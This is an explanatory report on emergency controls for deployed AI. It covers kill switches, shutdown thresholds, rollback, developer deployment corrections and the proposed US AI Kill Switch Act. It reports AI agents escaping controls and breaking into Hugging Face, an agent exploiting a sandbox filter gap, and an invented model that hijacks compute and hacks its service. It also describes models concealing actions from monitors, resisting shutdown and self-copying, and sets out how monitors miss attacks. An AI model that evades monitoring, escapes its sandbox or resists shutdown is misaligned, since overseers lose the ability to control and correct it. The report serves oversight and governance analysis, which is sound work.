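# Emergency controls for deployed AI systems: shutdown, pre-set thresholds and emergency retraining

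## What resilience controls are and how they differ from compliance

Resilience controls are arrangements an organisation prepares in advance to limit harm once a deployed AI system has begun to fail. The best known is the ability to stop the system quickly. Others are pre-set criteria for stopping it, an earlier version ready to take over, and a way to retrain it at short notice. Compliance measures are rule-based duties, such as impact assessments, record-keeping and audits, which an organisation meets mainly by showing that it took a required step. Most serve to make failure less likely.

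Two invented retailers, Alder and Birch, each let an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks as well as answering questions) pay refunds to customers. Alder has filed every assessment the law requires and its auditor has signed off, but nobody has ever tried to switch the agent off. Birch has less paperwork, but its staff practise stopping the agent every month and can do it in ten minutes. At six one Saturday morning, both agents start refunding purchases that nobody made. Alder's refunds continue until Monday. At Birch, a monitoring program raises an alarm, an on-call engineer cuts the agent off from the payment system, and clerks take over the refunds by hand.

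Outsiders can rarely tell which of the two a real AI company resembles. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers about five elements of an emergency response: a rollback of the model worldwide within 12 hours, tested in the past year; a tested way to restrict its functions quickly; a full live drill; a written plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock roster; and 24-hour contacts with government agencies. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI claimed everything except the drill. Elon Musk's xAI claimed the rollback and the restrictions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described its arrangements in its own words and was the only one of the three to cite a real use, the withdrawal of an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users too much. None of them reported a full live drill. These are the companies' own statements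 from mid-2025, and the rollback of an over-agreeable chatbot is weak evidence of how well a company would stop a model that was doing damage quickly. OpenAI has since overhauled its response system, after AI agents escaped their intended controls in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Its goal, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

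### How a model runs, and what it takes to stop one

Developers train a model by using a program to adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples and feedback. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced models, describes weights as the parameters that define how a model behaves. After training, the weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Running it to produce an answer or an action is called inference. Each user request starts a new round of inference, and the model does nothing without it. Stopping a model therefore means stopping inference, but there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios put it, because a powerful system runs across many computers at once.

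Who can stop copies of a model depends on who holds them. The weights of a hosted model stay on computers the developer controls, and customers send requests over the internet and receive outputs. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) calls this a "closed model". The developer can turn away one customer, withdraw a function or shut down the whole service. Any such change to a model's availability or abilities after release is a deployment correction. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this means nobody can recall them after release, so the developer can shut down only its own service. This limit matters more because the most advanced open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research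 Priorities* (2026).

A kill switch is any means of stopping a running AI system quickly, whether the developer, the user or a government holds it. A shutdown threshold is a criterion, set in advance, for when the operator must restrict or stop the system. For example, Birch might set its threshold at twice the normal hourly total of refunds.

Often the operator wants a working service back as well. If the developer has kept the weights of the previous version, it can do a rollback, which sends incoming requests to that version instead. Rollback is quick because nothing needs training, but it helps only if the older version lacks the fault. In emergency retraining, the developer changes the weights by training the model further on material chosen to remove the dangerous behaviour, then checks the result and releases it as a new version. This takes longer, and a fallback has to do the work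 in the meantime. The fallback may be a simpler program, another model or people, such as Birch's clerks.

### Resilience among the tools of regulation

The legal idea predates today's chatbots. In *Resilience*, the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017) thought that debate about new technologies was stuck between two camps that both tried to foresee and prevent harm. They proposed a wider scheme that sorts four governance tools by whether they act before or after harm and whether they let a technology go ahead or hold it back.

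Risk analysis acts before harm and is permissive. Regulators estimate the danger from evidence and reduce it to an acceptable level, as they can with a new chemical that laboratories can test on cells and animals. Precaution also acts before harm but is prohibitive. It blocks a technology, such as research that makes a flu virus more contagious, until someone has shown it to be safe. Liability acts after harm by making those responsible pay, for instance when a self-driving car crashes, and Marchant and Stevens class it as prohibitive. Resilience also acts after harm but is permissive. It lets a technology go ahead, as in their example of artificial intelligence, and tries to keep the damage small and brief.

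Resilience controls deal with failures after they happen, though much of the work comes first. An engineer installs a kill switch before launch, for example, but it is used only after something has broken. Marchant and Stevens divide such preparations into procedural and substantive tools. Procedural tools help an authority notice trouble and change course. They include monitoring of products already on the market, rules that expire unless lawmakers renew them, and emergency authority for agencies. Agencies need emergency authority because many major American regulations take six to eight years to complete. Substantive tools are the resources, powers and safeguards that must be ready when something goes wrong, such as money set aside for repairs, a power to recall approved products, redundant safety systems, stockpiles and kill switches.

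Two of Marchant and Stevens's cases bear directly on AI. Japan's nuclear industry apparently failed to stockpile robots that could enter highly radioactive areas, because owning them might have led the public to think an accident possible. An AI company that advertises its product as safe has a similar reason not to be seen rehearsing a shutdown. In the second case, the US Department of Agriculture loses its authority over a genetically modified crop once it has approved it. Marchant and Stevens think this probably makes the department too cautious beforehand, and that less precaution may be necessary wherever resilience is strong. It was unclear how strong resilience was in 2017, since several of the kill switches they could describe were "suicide genes" meant to kill engineered microbes that escaped, and nobody had shown that these worked in the wild.

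Marchant and Stevens's reason for placing AI under resilience is now dated. They judged the danger that a superintelligent system would destroy mankind to be "diffuse and distant", too remote to justify giving up the benefits, so they preferred to watch for real trouble and build in kill switches. The Hugging Face break-in was neither diffuse nor distant. Marchant and Stevens also conceded that the case for precaution is much stronger where the likely risks are serious and irreversible, so AI's place in their scheme depends on a forecast. By their rule, anyone who now expects irreversible harm from the most capable systems should move those systems to precaution, while anyone who expects mostly recoverable failures has better reason than in 2017 to want working emergency controls.

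Lawmakers at first adopted little of this. The law professor Margot Kaminski found in *The Developing Law of AI* (2023) that by far the most common instrument in new AI rules was the algorithmic impact assessment, in which a company or agency identifies, documents and often reduces risks before release. Supporters say that a good assessment lowers risk considerably and gives policymakers useful feedback, while critics say that in practice it can be a "meaningless box-ticking exercise". Kaminski complained that the rules left out bans, licensing, fail-safe modes (safe states that a system enters when it breaks) and most measures that apply after release.

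Kaminski's longer article, *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), compares five texts. Two American bills relied mainly on record-keeping and transparency after a system's release. The EU's data protection law, the draft EU AI Act and the voluntary framework from the US standards institute NIST went further, and the draft Act provided for monitoring and contemplated recalls. Kaminski argues that all five still underused "the tools of resilience": compulsory kill switches, "emergency training and protocols", and thresholds for shutting a system down. "Emergency training" here probably means preparing people, so emergency retraining of a model is a separate control that is not on Kaminski's list. The five texts date from 2023 or earlier, and some laws have since added duties of this kind.

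Companies' own safety policies are also stronger on prevention than on response. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) says leading developers make firm promises to withhold models that lack the required safeguards, but that their rollback, incident response and crisis management are ad hoc or underdeveloped. Response is weaker because a firm that invests in standby capacity bears the cost itself, while the benefit is shared by everyone a failure would have hurt.

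### A simple model of expected loss

A short formula brings out what each kind of measure contributes:

expected loss = probability of failure × harm per hour × hours until stopped

Compliance mostly lowers the probability of harm, while resilience lowers the amount of harm per hour and the number of hours it lasts. Marchant and Stevens similarly distinguish reducing the likelihood of harm from reducing its severity or duration. They give the example of a power company in a storm, which can try to limit how many homes lose power and then try to restore it quickly.

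To use invented numbers, suppose that a refund agent has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and that a failing agent pays out $20,000 an hour in false refunds. Suppose also that without preparation it runs for 50 hours, from six on Saturday morning to eight on Monday morning.

| Situation | Probability | Harm per hour | Hours | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 10% | $20,000 | 50 | $100,000 |
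| Assessments halve the probability | 5% | $20,000 | 50 | $50,000 |
| A cap on hourly refunds | 10% | $5,000 | 50 | $25,000 |
| A rehearsed stop with monitoring | 10% | $20,000 | 2 | $4,000 |
| Assessments and a rehearsed stop | 5% | $20,000 | 2 | $2,000 |
| An instant switch, but no monitoring or threshold | 10% | $20,000 | 48 | $96,000 |
| An untested stop that works half the time | 10% | $20,000 | 26 on average | $52,000 |

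Halving any factor in the formula halves the loss, so the formula itself does not favour resilience. The rehearsed stop reduces the loss so much because it can cut 50 hours to two. To get the same result from assessments alone, Alder would have to cut the probability of failure from 10 per cent to 0.4 per cent, and it would struggle to prove that it had.

The hours are counted from the moment the failure begins. Say that Alder needs 40 hours to notice the false refunds, eight more to settle who may stop the agent, and two to stop it. An instant switch saves only the last two hours, so it barely reduces the expected loss. Monitoring shortens the 40 hours, and a shutdown threshold shortens the eight. Because Birch has all three controls, it takes 90 minutes to notice, 20 to decide and ten to act, for a total of two hours.

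Birch can also check its figure by carrying out a stop and timing it. A company cannot observe the probability of a failure that has never happened, and people who estimate such probabilities tend to underestimate them. The legal scholar Noam Kolt observes that conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss dangers that look improbable or are hard to measure. In Kaminski's example from nuclear energy, regulators acted as though buried waste had no chance of escaping, although they knew they had not established this. The rock turned out to have fractures that let water through.

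The formula assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate, so it overstates the value of an early stop when most of the harm happens at once. If the agent published every customer's bank details in its first minute, stopping it after two hours would prevent almost none of the harm, and only making the leak less likely would help. This is why Marchant and Stevens make an exception for irreversible harm. Mengesha, who wants more resilience, also accepts that for existential risk, prevention "continues to dominate expected-value calculations", and argues only that even 99 per cent reliable prevention is unlikely to contain every failure. An early stop is worth more than the formula implies when the harm done each hour increases.

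The factors are also not independent. If Birch trusts its brake and launches a riskier agent with a 40 per cent chance of failure, its expected loss is still only $16,000. If the brake does not work, the expected loss is $400,000, four times what a retailer with no measures would expect to lose on the original agent. The advice that strong resilience permits less precaution is therefore only as good as the evidence that the brake works. The formula also leaves out the cost of stopping a system that was working properly.

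### The two kinds compared

| | Compliance measure | Resilience control |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A date or event in the rules, such as a launch or an annual review | A sign that the system is failing |
| Timing | Mostly before release, sometimes repeated | Preparation before release, use after the failure begins |
| Form of proof | A document: an assessment, a log, an audit report | A timed drill or a real stop |
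| Typical way of failing | The file is complete, but the danger that matters is not in it | The control does not work, comes too late, or nobody dares to use it |

Two questions in the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire illustrate the difference in proof. The Institute also asked developers whether the model they released was the same version that had gone through the final safety evaluations. A company can answer that from its records, but it can truthfully answer yes to the question about a tested rollback only if it has performed one.

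Both kinds of control can fail without anyone noticing. Mengesha points out that a policy may satisfy a company's internal compliance standards and still fail under a real shock. An unused kill switch looks the same whether or not it works, and it can stop working without anyone deciding to remove it. If engineers move the model to new servers, for example, last year's drill no longer covers the system that is running. A threshold's owner can move it, and if it trips too often, people stop taking it seriously and the pressure to relax it grows. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful.

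For some harms, an assessment works better than a resilience control. A recruitment system that marks down applicants from one ethnic group does a little damage with every decision, without setting off an alarm. Its operator could have a good kill switch for years and never see a reason to use it. Someone has to look for the bias, and a well-made impact assessment or audit obliges the company to do that.

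### Where the line blurs

Some compliance paperwork also builds resilience. Kaminski suggests that regulators could require companies to imagine several worst cases and plan for the worst of them. A company that takes this assessment seriously finds out who would have to act and what would take over if the system failed. A legal duty to monitor a system after release also helps people notice failures sooner.

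A resilience control can also be a compliance duty, as when the law requires a kill switch. The European Parliament called on robot designers to include kill switches as early as 2017. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would compel technology companies to build them into AI systems. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* attacks that plan. If such a rule accepts a company's statement that it has a switch as proof, a retailer whose switch works half the time can file the same page as one that rehearses every month, although the first expects to lose $52,000 a year and the second $4,000.

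A rule could instead require a timed stop of the live system, witnessed by an outsider and repeated after every major change. That would be harder for companies to fake, but each drill would interrupt the system. The rule would also need to define when the timing starts. The Future of Life Institute asked about rollback "within 12h" but did not specify when the 12 hours begin. If they begin when someone gives the order, Alder could easily pass the test, because the 48 hours it spent noticing the false refunds and arguing about them would not count.

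## The case for emergency controls run by the developer

When Birch's refund agent goes wrong, Birch can cut it off from the payment system, and the developer of the model behind it can refuse its requests. A government could order either company to act, but the company's engineers would still have to do the work. Senator John Kennedy's proposed shutdown law, the AI Emergency Button Act, would leave the shutdown switch with the companies, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill in September 2026.

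The developer's main advantage is that it has more information. Birch sees only its own agent, but the developer receives requests from every customer, so it can notice when the same fault appears at forty retailers at once or when one person tries the same trick through several accounts. It also has the model's earlier versions, its training records and staff who have seen it misbehave before, all of which help to tell an emergency from a false alarm. However, the developer's logs record what Birch's agent asked and what the model answered, not whether a shopper actually returned a toaster. Birch might well notice false refunds first, so it needs its own switch whatever the developer does.

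In *Deployment corrections* (2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, O'Brien, Ee and Williams set out how a developer could organise its emergency controls. They took the structure of their plan from cybersecurity, where companies have long practised responding to break-ins. The plan covers only models that the developer hosts, because they consider such restrictions "largely unenforceable" on models that anyone can download.

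They expect some dangers to get past even careful testing. A model may interact badly with other companies' systems, or recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Users also find ways to get more out of a model that has not changed. In one of their invented cases, a developer raises the number of prompts a customer may send each hour. This makes autonomous agents practical that used to stall a few minutes into every hour, and an opposition group uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The developer learns of the campaign from journalists rather than from its own logs, and brings back the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits.

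### From one account to a full shutdown

The case for developer control also rests on the developer's ability to act in small steps. O'Brien and colleagues sort deployment corrections into five groups, ranging from limits on single users to shutdown. They treat rollback mainly as a fallback, but it also fits as a step between partial limits and shutdown.

| Correction | What the developer switches off | What keeps running | How it reverses the step |
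|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on a user | An account or its access key | The model and all other accounts | Restores the account or issues a new key |
| Limit on frequency | Requests above a set number per hour | The same service, at a lower volume | Raises the number |
| Limit on a feature or tool | A permission, such as web browsing, or one type of output | Ordinary answers | Restores the permission or loosens the filter |
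| Limit on a use | Access for one kind of application | All other applications | Changes the policy and readmits customers |
| Rollback | The servers' use of the current version | An earlier version | Sends requests to a repaired version |
| Shutdown | Access to the model, or the inference servers themselves | Only the fallbacks | Restarts the servers and reopens access, if the weights still exist |

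The developer can cut off a customer by cancelling its access key, the secret code that the customer's software sends with each request to identify its account. The developer's servers then refuse any request that carries the key. The developer can also keep a blocklist of users to refuse or an allowlist of the only users to serve. An allowlist lets it keep a hospital connected while it cuts off everyone else. These limits are less precise when people reach the model through another company's product. If someone misuses the model through a company's shopping assistant, the developer may see only that company's key, and must either ask the company to find the culprit or cut off all of the company's customers.

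The developer can limit how often a model is used by capping prompts, users, applications built on the model, or the model's calls to other software. Like the cap on refunds in the earlier example, this lowers the harm per hour and gives the developer time to investigate. It helps against a flood of disinformation but not against one answer that explains how to make a pathogen, because it doesn't make any single answer safer.

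An agent acts through tools. The model writes an instruction, for example to open a web page, and an ordinary program carries it out. If the developer withdraws permission to use a tool, the program ignores the instruction, but the model can still answer questions. The developer can also filter outputs that look like malicious code, or reduce how much text the model can take in at once, which makes long tasks harder. O'Brien and colleagues group retraining with these controls because it targets a single ability.

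A limit on a use is harder to enforce, because there is no switch for "medical advice" or "controlling a power station". The developer has to write the ban into its terms, find out who its customers are and what they do, and cut off the accounts of those who break it. It can also offer a version of the model that is good at one job and poor at others.

A developer can shut down a model by no longer serving it but keeping its weights in storage, or by cutting the power to the part of the data centre that runs it. The developer may also promise not to bring the model back until an independent reviewer agrees. The most drastic option is to destroy the weights, which is irreversible unless another copy survives.

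Companies that run agents can buy a similar range of controls. Axios reports that Agent Kill Switch, sold by Salesforce's MuleSoft, can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and then blocks the passwords and keys the agent needs. These companies can therefore take small steps too, but only the developer can apply them to every customer at once.

Sometimes the small steps fail. In another invented case, attackers use a leaked rival model to write prompts that get past a developer's filters, and the developer's model starts giving out dangerous information, including a process for making airborne rabies. The developer considers keeping trusted customers connected, but the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and continue, so it removes the model for everyone.

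### The four stages of a response

O'Brien and colleagues divide the response into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. To prepare, the developer first lists the ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe and traces each to a specific weakness, such as a careless insider or a faulty login system. The developer then decides what evidence would trigger which correction. In one example, the trigger is proof that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Staff respond by holding an emergency meeting, restricting the current model to safety-critical customers and moving everyone else to the previous version.

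Other companies also have to prepare. Customers in safety-critical work need to agree with the developer on a fallback, and their contracts should allow the developer to interrupt the service. If a partner or cloud provider runs its own copies of the model, the developer may need that company's help to shut them down. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep control of access to their models and to take special care where a partner has the weights.

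The plan must also specify who decides. A filter that waited for a manager's approval would let the pathogen design through, so some corrections have to be automatic. Staff also need the authority to act manually when a danger falls outside every threshold. O'Brien and colleagues leave the exact division of authority to each developer, but they point to Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. Amazon adopted the idea for customer service, where support agents can withdraw a product after reports of defects.

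During monitoring, the developer retests the released model, scans prompts and answers, and collects reports from users, outside researchers and the press. A security operations centre, a team that usually watches a company's systems day and night, sorts the alerts into real incidents, alerts from tests the company approved, and false alarms.

The most detailed of the invented cases shows how late an alert can come. A model secretly takes over computing power meant for other users, and between one and two in the morning about 15 per cent of all answers have nothing to do with the question. People see only a tenth of these bad answers because most answers go to other software. The developer has set its system to restrict the service when users mark 3 per cent of answers as unsatisfactory. If that means 3 per cent of all answers, and everyone who sees a bad answer complains, complaints reach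 only 1.5 per cent in the first hour. They reach 3 per cent at about three in the morning, when nearly a third of all answers are wrong.

Automated monitors also miss things. Axios reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20. The attacks were designed to be difficult, so the results do not measure how often the monitoring would miss ordinary faults, but they weaken the claim that a developer will notice trouble because it has the logs.

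Execution starts once staff have confirmed a serious incident. The developer warns the relevant agencies and other companies, judges how severe the incident is, and contains it before trying to repair the cause. Disabling one account might be enough to contain the pathogen incident. If the user has already circulated the design, containment has failed, but limiting other users' access can still prevent a repeat. In the stolen computing power incident, the automatic limit leaves a few essential customers connected, and they keep getting wrong answers. By five in the morning, the analysts believe that someone has hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the leader of the security team consults the plan and shuts the model down without asking them. Staff discover only afterwards that the model itself was the hacker, and they keep the earlier versions offline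 too in case those have the same tendency.

Recovery is the decision whether and how to bring the model back. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for restoring a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure, with tests by outsiders if possible. They also cite the Covid-19 vaccine trials as an example of shared authority. The company or an independent safety board could pause a trial when a participant fell ill, but more people had to agree to restart it. Regulators in five countries had to agree before AstraZeneca could resume one trial. An AI developer could copy that arrangement by letting one person stop a model and requiring several to restart it. During recovery, the developer also notifies customers, starting with those whose work is critical to safety, pays any refunds and looks into why its earlier checks missed the fault.

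### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

OpenAI rewrote much of its procedure after the Hugging Face break-in. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. These detectors pass possible problems to larger automated investigators, which examine what the model did with its tools, any reasoning they can read and the full sequence of events. By late October OpenAI had four automated layers ahead of the human response, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). In August it estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covers.

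OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting suspicious activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so they have to pause it if they are still unsure. Under these targets, an agent could run for about an hour between the first suspicion and the decision to stop it.

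In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), OpenAI adds clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The company had reason to add them because the leaders who handled a security incident in July did not know about a related unauthorised message board, which one of its teams had seen agents using in late May.

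OpenAI repeated its aim of fully automatic shutdown in a letter to two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026), the company wrote that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". Casar (2026), who dates the letter to 31 August, called it "insufficient", partly because OpenAI had not released the logs of the break-in.

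Less than three weeks later, on 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the network filter of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. Stan, drawing on OpenAI's own report, writes that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models.

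In the OpenAI episode, the automatic stop failed and the manual one worked, though slowly. This supports the conclusion of *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) that nobody should rely on a single layer of defence. The paper gives the example of an American bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. Three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb failed, and the last prevented a detonation.

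By November OpenAI had built a faster way to stop its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains the mechanism in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026). The monitoring system sends Control Room the identification number of the suspect job. The next time that job requests inference, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and, if not, refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it until it is restored.

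The 35 seconds do not include the time taken to reach a decision. If Control Room had worked as described on 20 September, and the staff member who acknowledged the alert had given the order immediately, the agent would have had access to the chatbot for about 16 minutes instead of about two hours and 40 minutes. Control Room also covers only research, and OpenAI's published times are for research jobs, so they are weak evidence of how quickly it could withdraw ChatGPT. OpenAI says that its customer services run on a more centralised design and already have their own means of taking a model down.

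In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. This was a partial restriction that limited one tool, and the company could still run the models and test them offline. It can end the suspension by restoring the connection. The drawback is that offline tests reveal less about how a model behaves on the real internet. Because the suspension applied only to Anthropic's own evaluations, the company did not have to take anything away from paying customers.

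### The developer's conflict of interest

A company that stops its own product loses revenue immediately, while the disaster it prevents may never become visible. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is a serious problem. Customers whose applications break may move to a rival, and a cautious developer may fall behind a reckless one. The pressure to keep a model running grows as more businesses depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours over toxic messages, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for many customers to rely on it.

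Suppose that taking a model offline for a weekend would cost its developer $5 million, and that leaving it running carries a 2 per cent chance of a $1 billion disaster. The expected harm is $20 million, so the public would want the model stopped. But if the developer would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is $2 million, so it would expect to save $3 million by leaving the model running.

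If the developer could remove nine-tenths of the risk by switching off one tool, at a cost of $500,000, its own expected loss would fall by $1.8 million, so it would have good reason to do this without outside pressure. The expected harm to the public would fall to $2 million, and a $5 million shutdown would no longer be worth it for anyone. This is probably the best argument for developer control, because a company's interests coincide with the public's more often when it can act in small steps. When no small step works, as with the airborne rabies, their interests conflict as much as before.

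The developer can deal with those cases by committing itself in advance. It can program some corrections to happen automatically, or accept a penalty for ignoring its own plan. In the example, any penalty above $3 million would make stopping the cheaper choice. The developer can also lower the cost of stopping by agreeing on refunds with customers beforehand and exempting emergencies from its promises about uninterrupted service. A voluntary promise is weaker, because the company can rewrite it. Voluntary promises have also tended to leave this subject out. Ee and colleagues found that monitoring and incident response after release were among the gaps in the commitments leading AI companies made in July 2023.

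Naming decision-makers helps because a security chief with clear authority can act in an emergency without first persuading the sales department. But the company still employs that person, and a decision that costs the company millions may hurt their career. OpenAI has rules on who can stop a run, but it did not identify those people in its August post, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how independent they are.

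O'Brien and colleagues also want staff to train for both likely and especially damaging incidents, including kinds of behaviour nobody has seen before. Drills help people act faster and with less hesitation, and they reveal switches that do not work, but they do little to make a company stop its model if it would prefer not to.

Coordination between firms reduces the fear of losing customers to a rival, because customers have less reason to switch if several developers restrict similar models on the same evidence. Banks already share warnings about cyberattacks through a common organisation, and AI developers could do the same for dangerous behaviour in their models. However, competition law limits what rivals may agree, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that effective cooperation may need outside incentives such as regulation.

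The record so far is mixed. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the wider security work. A company will evidently stop expensive work at times, but this work was research, and the pause came after a very public break-in. Before the break-in, according to Casar, OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and the company let its evaluations continue both times.

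Outsiders have trouble judging such decisions because the developer controls the evidence. The developer is best placed to respond because it holds the logs, but holding them also lets it decide how much anyone else learns about a late response. Rep. Casar complained that OpenAI gave only six days of supervised access to investigators it had picked itself, and a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites reports that OpenAI restricted independent auditing. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Casar's office objected that Anthropic had not said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year.

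O'Brien and colleagues think that shutdown in particular may need regulatory oversight, industry standards or financial incentives behind it, not just developers' goodwill. They think governments could require developers to submit their response plans, as nuclear and chemical plants already must, with severe penalties for those that fail to comply.

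## The case for a legal duty and a government power to order shutdown

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that Hugging Face had no part in and could not stop. Supporters of legislation argue from cases like this that much of the harm a model does can fall on people outside the company that runs it, but only the company can stop the model, and doing so may cost it money. They therefore want developers to have a legal duty to keep a working kill switch and the government to have the power to order its use. The duty would be useful even without a government order, because a company's own staff also need a working switch.

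### Why supporters want the law involved

A government power to order shutdown is meant for a company that could stop its model but hesitates. The developer in the earlier example expected to save $3 million by leaving a dangerous model running over a weekend. An official who orders a shutdown loses no revenue and can fine a company that disobeys.

An emergency can require stopping more than one company's models. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a proposal from a group that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, describes a regulator who has evidence of an imminent emergency and must shut down several companies' systems at once. It also describes a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system and might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. A single government order to all the companies would remove each one's fear of losing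 customers to a rival, and they would not need an agreement among themselves that competition law might forbid.

An emergency is also a bad time to work out who has the authority to order a shutdown. The office of Congressman Ted Lieu (2026), in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, complains that officials had to fall back "awkwardly" on export law to take two Anthropic models offline. Lieu, a California Democrat, wants the government to have "clear authority and process". If a law settles this beforehand, officials do not have to search for a statute that fits, and the company has less reason to delay while its lawyers question whether the order is valid.

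Some supporters also expect a commercial benefit. Mark Beall, the president of the AI Policy Network, argues in the same announcement that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", and that developers who can stop their agents will release them sooner and win more customers. Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that companies are already asking AI suppliers for similar kill-switch terms in their contracts. Such contracts could reduce the need for a law, but they would not protect a company attacked by somebody else's agent.

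### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. It had not become law by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The bill would give the new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency.

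The Act applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. To be covered, a company must run such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer it to others through a hosted service or similar channel. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Bhargava expects few companies to reach that figure, and reads the bill as aimed at the leading developers and the first layer of firms that build systems on their models. Birch, which only uses an agent to pay refunds, would have no duties under the Act.

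Both figures leave gaps. A company that released its first such model in January 2027 would have no duties until 2028, even if the model earned billions in its first months. The computing threshold depends on a price that changes. If a developer used 50 million hours of chip time at $2.50 an hour, the total would be $125 million and the Act would apply. If the price then fell to $1.80, the same computing would cost $90 million, and it is unclear whether the model would still be covered, because the Act does not specify which date's price applies. However, the Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could correct such problems then.

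Within 90 days of the Act becoming law, the Secretary would have to make a rule requiring each covered company to be able to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk;
- shut the system down.

The Act does not define "shut down", so it is hard to say what the last item adds to the first. The third item is the most precise because it would let a company, for example, refuse every request that resembled a particular attack while still serving everyone else.

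The Secretary must also consider requiring a wider range of measures, matched to how serious and immediate a risk is. A company could slow inference, limit users' access, give the system less computing power, disable one of its abilities, suspend it or shut it down. It could also move work that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. The list resembles the one O'Brien and colleagues drew up for developers, and the Act uses their term, "deployment corrections". But the Secretary could decide not to require these measures, and must consider the danger that using them would disrupt critical infrastructure.

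Four kinds of event count as a covered incident:

| Covered incident | Does anyone have to suffer harm? |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | No |
| Behaviour the developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Yes |
| The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No |
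| The system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission | No |

The emphasis on sabotage and concealment reflects what researchers have seen in experiments. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Lieu's office, says that in controlled tests, advanced models have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid shutdown.

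A company must report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. That may be soon enough to learn from a failure but too late to stop one, because the Secretary cannot order a company to stop something that nobody has told the government about. The Act also exempts the non-public information in these reports from freedom of information laws, so outsiders may never see it.

### From the order to the appeal

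If the Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, concludes that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary can order the company to respond in proportion to the incident, up to a full shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic record of what the system did. It must also warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department then checks compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review, and the Secretary reports to Congress.

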